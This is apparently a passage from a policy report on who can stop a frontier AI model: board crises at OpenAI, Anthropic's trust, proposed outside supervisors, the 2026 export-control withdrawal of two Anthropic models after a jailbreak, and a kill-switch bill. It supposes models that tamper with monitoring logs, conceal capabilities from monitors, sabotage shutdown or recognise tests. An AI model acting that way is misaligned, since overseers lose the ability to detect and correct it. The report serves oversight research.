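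Sudden shocks are even harder for polycentric systems to handle. McGinnis calls coordination failure the "Achilles' heel" of polycentric governance, and says these systems tend to accumulate veto points, which favour small changes over large ones. Aviation regulators had decades to build common procedures, and international rules already gave the countries involved in a crash a place in the investigation. But Mengesha fears that in an AI crisis, the people in charge would be having the crucial conversations for the first time.

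Uncertainty makes cooperation less likely. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to collectively contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know the threshold, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. A misalignment warning creates similar uncertainty, because nobody knows how much longer the model can safely run.

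### Plans for coordinating

Mengesha proposes a public registry of crisis plans. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance how they would respond to a given scenario, what would trigger the response and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps. Some participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

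In the monitoring logs example, the company's plan might assume that the allied government could move its tax office to a backup within two days, while the government's plan allows three weeks. It would be much better to discover this mismatch before the warning. The proposal borrows from nuclear safety, where countries share a standard way to classify incidents, and from public health, where they must report certain threats within a fixed time. These are reasonable precedents, but Mengesha reports no trial of the registry.

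Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, uses banking regulation as a model and focuses on AI systems that companies use internally. Researchers and companies would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialist groups that are independent of the reporting company and already have plans in place. This could help when a trick that defeats one company's safeguards also works on its rivals' models.

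Mehta also suggests ways to decide which models need the strictest controls. One is a score that multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, both rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 would score 40. A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for reach to avoid treating a powerful model as harmless.

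Another measure counts hours of expert testing but gives less weight to hours from testers with limited access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours of testing through a public interface count as much as 100 hours with full access to the model. Foreign regulators could spend months testing a model from outside and still know less about it than the company's own staff.

The evidence for this plan is also thin. Mehta presents it as a voluntary pilot, the exercises to test it have not yet taken place, and the two US agencies that would run it have no power to require reports. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Elinor Ostrom's principles to AI agents inside companies, but it is mainly theoretical and does not test whether separate authorities can coordinate a stop.

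Mehta would link the national clearinghouses through mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's work. This saves effort, but it can spread one regulator's mistake to all the others, which defeats the purpose of having several. In a safer version, a warning from one country would prompt an immediate review in the rest, but each country, or at least a few of them, would still test a model independently before declaring it safe.

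## Company boards: authority on paper and in practice

The company that built a model will usually see a misalignment warning before any regulator does. Its board has the formal authority to respond almost however it likes, because it appoints the chief executive, who can tell engineers to hold back a release or switch off a running model. Its effective authority is what it can do without anyone reversing or ignoring its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors found that their effective authority fell far short of their formal authority.

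### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2023 it ran its business through a subsidiary that could pay investors limited profits, but the nonprofit's board still controlled both organizations. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied the computers and held rights to use OpenAI's technology, but it had no seat on the board.

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Dismissing Altman required four votes, and Sutskever and the three outside members voted to do so.

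OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and removed Brockman as chair. In its statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return.

On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. The employees also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered their planned share sale, which valued the company at $86 billion. Sutskever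 also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him.

The board kept its legal right to dismiss Altman, but the consequences of using it changed. Suppose the board's control over the research was 50 out of 100 under Altman and would have risen to 80 under a new chief executive. On Friday the directors thought they were choosing 80 over 50. By Monday, keeping Altman out would have sent most of the research to Microsoft, where their control would have been close to zero. Taking him back under a mostly new board, with control at perhaps 40, had become the better option.

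Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's staff would appear on a formal list of veto players, so MacIntyre's counting rule would leave out both. But an analyst could have identified them in advance, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology and afford its researchers' salaries, and OpenAI could do little without those researchers.

Later accounts explain more about the directors' reasons. Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. These accounts can both be true, because a board that cannot trust what it is told about safety has a problem even if it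 has no concerns about a particular product.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, drawing heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussion. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and he thought the inexperienced board had rushed it.

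Sutskever also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with him. If the three directors who left earlier in 2023 had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and four votes would not have been enough to remove Altman.

A board made up of the chief executive's allies has the same formal powers as any other, but it is an absorbed veto player because it accepts whatever management would accept. OpenAI's board stopped being absorbed in November 2023, when it fired chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within days.

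The dispute was about a chief executive. Holding back one model might provoke much less resistance, because a two-week delay need not threaten anyone's career.

### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) is stricter than an ordinary public benefit charter. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

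A Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security and can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, has compared these commitments with OpenAI's publicly known actions. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

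The delays are better evidence than a clause in a contract, but OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee asked for them. If they did the company little harm, they don't show whether it would accept one that did it serious harm.

The committee's independence is also in doubt. As of September 2026, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors, including Kolter, who are not on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not named the second a month before that deadline. The two directors it had added in July sat on both boards, and both ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

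On the earlier scale of restrictions, an unreleased model is at 100. Suppose management wants to release it with restrictions at 30 and the company's board prefers 40. A committee whose ideal point is 35 would accept any terms that management and the board both accept, so its veto would change nothing. A committee at 70 would reject anything below 40, so management could not release the model at 30.

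Overlapping membership does not prove that the committee is at 35, since one of its members at the time of the restructuring, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman. The theory of absorption also assumes that everyone already knows what each choice will do. In practice, even a committee that wants exactly what management wants can notice something management has missed, which may be how this committee's requests for data came to delay models.

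The committee needs time and information to notice problems, though. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about early signs of the 2026 escape of its test agents.

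It is also unclear whether the committee could stop a model already running inside the company. The agreements mention halting releases, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. Management can stop internal work, and did so in the summer of 2026, when it paused some training and testing of Astra, a model approaching the company's highest risk level for hacking ability. OpenAI's main safety policy had promised further safeguards before any model reached that level, but the company had not yet written them.

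Overruling the committee might not require a public dispute. The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent that OpenAI has not released, so outsiders cannot tell how easily the board could narrow that authority. The state attorneys general can at least object if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two centres of power. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) counts four board seats controlled by the trust and three by the founders' vote.

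*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To halt a model, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. OpenAI's committee has more direct power, at least over releases.

If the three directors elected by the founders' vote oppose a halt, all four trust-elected directors must support it for it to pass. If each of the four has an 80 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model, like the reviewers in the earlier example, and they judge independently, the board will halt such a model only 41 percent of the time.

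A vacant seat makes it harder for trust-elected directors to order a halt. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, but one of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still vacant in October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so three trust-elected directors facing three opponents could not have ordered a halt that he opposed.

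It has been hard to establish who can override the trust, because Anthropic had not published its governing agreement. An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently change or overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule it if the employees join them. If that is right, the trust is least likely to be overruled when founders and employees disagree, though at OpenAI in 2023 the staff and chief executive were on the same side.

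The trust's powers are also partly hidden. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block major decisions under undisclosed terms. loops found that the charter gives the trust a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the trust time to act through its directors but does not let it veto the action.

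The trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. This protects them from investors, but a group that selects its own members could gradually come to share management's views without any change in its formal powers. So far the trust has visibly used its authority only to appoint directors. There is no publicly known case of it removing one, or of directors it appointed halting a model against management's wishes.

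Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its directors are allowed to consider money in safety decisions. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reports Cornell professor Sarah Kreps's view that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI's rule is stricter but hard to enforce, because a director worried about revenue could justify the same decision by citing the mission.

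A long halt at Anthropic could be very costly. Zinner reports that nearly all of the company's contractual commitments are for computing, and that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Amazon and Google each own more than 13 percent of the company. Their shares carry no general vote, and Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either. But contracts with suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it misses rent. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has applied pressure.

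### Founders and parent companies

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman, and his shares carry more than half the votes. The directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors. Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which took over his AI company xAI in 2026. These boards can advise, and a director who resigned in protest would attract attention, but the boards cannot keep a model switched off for long if the founder wants it on.

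Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind's management can hold back a model on its own, but Alphabet can overrule it. Microsoft's AI laboratory has a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist being shut down, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, the code leaves open who decides to shut them down.

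One person in control can stop a model quickly, and companies have often stopped parts of their services. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of release, because the model had become too flattering. In July 2025 xAI suspended written replies from its chatbot Grok after it praised Hitler.

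All these faults were public and embarrassing, so stopping quickly also served the company's commercial interests. A chief executive would face much less pressure over ambiguous logs that only a few engineers have seen. A founder's halt could also be as short-lived as the Malaysian budget cuts of 1997.

### A stop held by an outsider

Rosenbacke and colleagues think every developer should publicly answer three questions: who inside the company can say no and who is accountable for saying yes; who outside checks the decision and what that person can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

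Kolter's testimony partly answers this for OpenAI. It includes a name and the number of formal requests, which was two, but no dates. According to the paper, it is more informative to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A company that listens to its critics early may seldom need to stop anything.

According to the paper, no laboratory has yet described anyone outside the company who has the power to order a halt. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Microsoft is open to independent auditors, but neither plan gives these outsiders that power.

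The OpenAI Foundation comes closest to being an exception. It is legally separate from the company, and its committee can halt a release. But the outsider described in the paper must not depend on the company for money or answer to it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and its shares in the company are worth nearly $200 billion. A halt that reduced the shares' value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. When they make safety decisions, its directors must ignore a loss that an outsider with no shares would not face.

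The paper proposes putting a supervisor inside each laboratory, with an employee's access and the power to halt a short list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

The supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person, then with the board, then with an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them.

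For the third question, each laboratory would publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model every four months, but each review takes six and the team can do only one at a time. The first model waits six months for its review to finish, the second eight and the third ten. The laboratory would also state in advance which checks must finish before the next step, so that the backlog would eventually force a pause. According to the paper, a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

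A supervisor could also stop harmless work. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this risk but want rules on how much evidence a stop needs and how long it can last, a quick appeal, and a short emergency stop, similar to the 48-hour halt described earlier, that only the independent body can extend. They also want reviews of the supervisor's decisions not to act, because otherwise it would have to explain only its decisions to stop work.

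Capture is harder to prevent. The paper proposes paying supervisors from a pooled fund, giving them fixed terms, making them wait before taking a job at the laboratory, and recording and publishing every limit on their access. These measures should help keep the supervisor from becoming another absorbed veto player, but the paper acknowledges that supervisors would still depend on the laboratory for access and often for expertise.

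Independence does not guarantee action either. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Commercial pressure is the most serious difficulty, because a laboratory that accepts a binding stop may fall behind rivals that do not. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with publication, since a laboratory can name its decision-makers and publish its review times without slowing down or revealing technical secrets. The stops on training and release would take effect only after a set number of laboratories had signed, as some treaties do. They also expect hospitals, banks and other customers to prefer suppliers whose decisions they can defend. They admit that this depends on buyers asking about those decisions, and that otherwise the first laboratory to act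 takes on the burden of better governance and gets nothing in return.

The case for the proposal rests mainly on analogy. The paper collects fifty older safeguards, from referees to bank supervision, and finds that almost all began as a single rule adopted by one party. But the list includes only rules that survived, so it cannot show how many similar ones disappeared without any effect. The paper discloses that three of its four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

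Even a well-written contract could fail as OpenAI's board did. A laboratory facing a halt to years of work could leave the agreement, restructure or move the project abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business. Such a condition would have mattered in 2023, when the board's opponents could take their work to a company with its own money and computers. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect these conditions to bind only companies willing to accept them, and conclude that a law will be needed for the rest.

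## One official's order: the June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models without passing a new law. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, and the order needed only one official's signature.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which seemed to rule this out. Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a highly capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under one clause, nothing in the section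 on the framework authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. But the clause applies only to that section, and a later section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role in designing the framework, but it already had power over exports.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the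 launch. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times story, reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the launch, citing people close to the matter.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's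 Fable* (Axios, 2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The deadline passed with the models still running. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Both were offline by about 10 p.m.

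Lutnick's letter did not formally order a shutdown. But American export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered many domestic customers and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have expected this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei realised the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

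According to the same account, Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, so he did not overrule his colleagues on his own. Still, nobody outside the executive branch had to agree, and the approval that agencies had reportedly given Fable a few days earlier did not bind him.

### Nineteen days to come back

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

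The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It did not call these promises conditions, but Lutnick mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases in his letter of 26 June, which suggests that they were part of the deal.

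More people took part in lifting the restrictions than in imposing them. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, rejected Anthropic's first fixes, and that the heads of various agencies gradually approved later ones. Lutnick could have lifted the restrictions as quickly as he had imposed them, but he appears to have chosen to wait for the others. The president could presumably have overruled any of them, so they were not veto players in Tsebelis's sense. A different secretary, or the same one under more pressure from customers, might have restored Fable within days without any fix.

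The order also changed the bargaining. Suppose that, on the earlier scale of restrictions, Anthropic wanted 30 and the administration wanted 60. While the models ran at 30, Anthropic lost nothing by refusing a change. Once the fallback was a complete shutdown at 100, Anthropic would have accepted anything milder. But the administration would also have accepted anything above 20 rather than keep the models off permanently, so the terms depended partly on which side could wait longer. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the government could have disrupted the sale. Allies that had lost access complained to the administration, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift the restrictions.

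### A request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI's next model differently. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company says it had shared the participants' names with the government, and objects to such a process becoming the "long-term default." TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case, which would give it much more power than seeing a list of names.

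CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model for general release, and OpenAI released it two days later. A White House official denied this clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

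The official was formally right, since no order prevented OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Fable 5 was still offline that day, and any company in OpenAI's position had to consider what might happen if it refused.

The invented company from the earlier examples earns $20 million a week from a model. Waiting 13 days, the gap between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release, would cost it about $37 million. Releasing at once would cost nothing unless an order followed, in which case a 19-day shutdown like Fable's would cost about $54 million. On revenue alone, the company should wait only if it saw more than a 68 percent chance of an order. If a shutdown would also cost it $100 million in lost customers and a delayed share sale, that threshold would fall to 24 percent. So a polite request can give the government something close to a veto if companies think an order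 might come next.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but it did not publish the text. An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. The companies at a White House meeting the next day agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

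*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release. During that time, employees have limited access to the model, and detailed logs record who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, carry out the review.

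It is not publicly known whether one of those officials could delay a release by objecting or whether a majority would have to object. If the 30 days are a firm limit, the reviewers are not veto players, and their objections would matter mainly because the Commerce Department could follow them with an order.

The framework also leaves out open models, whose developers publish the weights. A review before release matters most for these models because nobody can withdraw them afterward, though the White House may have had good reasons to avoid burdening their developers.

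Secrecy may weaken a voluntary scheme too. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies outside the August meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In September, a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

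### Who had to agree

The table separates formal consent from what seems to have happened in practice.

| Step | If nobody had acted | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 goes on sale, 9 June | It stays unreleased | Anthropic. The government tested it but had no formal veto. |
| Both models go offline, 12 June | They keep running | Lutnick, at Trump's direction |
| Mythos 5 returns for listed users, 26 June | It stays off | Lutnick and Anthropic |
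| Fable 5 returns, 1 July | It stays off | Lutnick and Anthropic. In practice, also CAISI, the NSA and several agency heads. |
| GPT-5.6 has a limited release, 26 June | It stays unreleased | OpenAI, which accepted a White House request |
| GPT-5.6 has a general release, 9 July | It stays limited | OpenAI. In practice, probably the administration too. |

Only the withdrawal on 12 June went against a company's wishes, and it needed the fewest people to agree. It did depend on Anthropic to carry it out, but Lutnick had threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

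### Security or leverage?

The administration says that it acted for security reasons and that Anthropic could have avoided the order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a senior official blames the company's "recklessness" and its failure to take the government's concerns seriously. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused a fix, and that officials gave no details of the problem in their first call.

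Evidence supports the security explanation. Anthropic confirms that Amazon's technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials were also uneasy before the launch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 approved to use Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration also restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later, although OpenAI's chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit the week before.

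The jailbreak itself is weaker evidence. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the government had overreacted. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That reply has some merit, because a better jailbreak might have given users Mythos's full hacking ability, even though Anthropic's tests show that this one gave them little.

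The other explanation is that the administration used the jailbreak as leverage over a company it disliked. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the June order to this dispute. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggests that if a perfect fix proved impossible, the dispute might come down to Anthropic's attitude.

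A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Relations had been improving that spring, and US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models. A grudge against Anthropic alone also would not explain the request to OpenAI. But security concerns alone do not explain why OpenAI got a request and weeks of discussion while Anthropic got 90 minutes and then a threat of prosecution. Most likely, both played a part. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic probably needed less evidence to act against it, and Anthropic's dismissal of the jailbreak as minor would have confirmed their suspicions.

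The government's evidence might settle more of this. A US official says the government ran tests, but Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Reporters who saw the letter give different accounts of it. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries. Both accounts could be true if he named a general danger without saying why these two models posed it.

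### Is this licensing?

Critics call the new arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that companies need the government's permission in practice though no law requires it. One person told Axios the day after the withdrawal that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. Conner (2026) still used the term in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

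Lutnick's letter formally required Anthropic to apply for a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dispute is over whether other models face a de facto licensing requirement. The administration can point to the executive order, which makes testing voluntary, and to its statement that companies decide when to release. But officials have also made statements that are hard to reconcile with this. One told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. When Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

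The critics seem right about the effect on the largest laboratories. Under an ordinary licensing system, a company would at least know what standard it had to meet and how to challenge a refusal. A company planning its next release in July 2026 had to guess the standard from what had happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic itself says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

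Lutnick's legal authority was also uncertain. Reuters reports that the order was the Commerce Department's first use of a power over emerging technologies that a 2018 law gave it. Export control experts doubted that the power applied, because most customers use a model remotely and never receive a copy. A court challenge might have overturned the order, but the models would probably have stayed withdrawn in the meantime.

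### Misuse and misalignment

The case shows that one official can stop a frontier model within hours, but not that stopping this one was right. Anthropic had received no report of a jailbreak leading to harm, which is what we would expect whether the model was harmless or the order came in time to prevent an attack.

The withdrawal is also a limited guide to how officials would handle a misalignment warning, because they were worried about what people might do with the models. Neither side suggested that Fable or Mythos was pursuing goals of its own. Anyone with access to Fable could try to repeat Amazon's jailbreak, so Anthropic could quickly run the same test on other models and argue about the results. But the logs in the earlier example might record something that never happened again. An official would then have to act on weaker evidence, or wait for better evidence while the model kept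 running.

The official might not hear about the logs. Amazon discovered the jailbreak because it could use Fable, and it was willing to report a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. An outside customer could not see a model tampering with its monitoring tools inside the laboratory. A fix would also be harder to check than a classifier that blocks a known jailbreak, because a misaligned model may recognise the tests.

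Export controls would be an especially poor tool against a model that was sabotaging its developer's own safety work. Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using both models after the public lost access. The order would have allowed such a model to stay in use inside the company, where it could do the most damage.

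## Laws and courts: who may order a shutdown and who can reverse it

Export controls fitted the June case badly because Congress wrote them for other purposes. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law." Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, co-sponsored by the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a power meant for shutting down AI models. Whether it would help after a misalignment warning depends mostly on how the bill defines its terms.

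### The AI Kill Switch Act as a procedure

Under the Kill Switch bill, a company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security. The Homeland Security Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but decide alone whether an incident had occurred. The Homeland Security Secretary could then order anything from blocking one account to a complete shutdown, if the order was proportionate to the incident.

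The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

The shutdown order would have no expiry date, so a model taken offline would stay off unless the Secretary, a court or a new law ended the order. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report, but since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress cannot cancel an executive decision simply by voting against it. It would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

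The president could also dismiss a Secretary who refused to lift an order, so a shutdown would be secure against Congress but not against a president who changed his mind.

The maximum fine for defying an order is $20 million a day, which might not be enough to deter the largest companies. That is a week's revenue for the invented company in the earlier examples, but a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably deter such a company more than the fine would.

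### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could act only after an incident "has occurred." The bill lists four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

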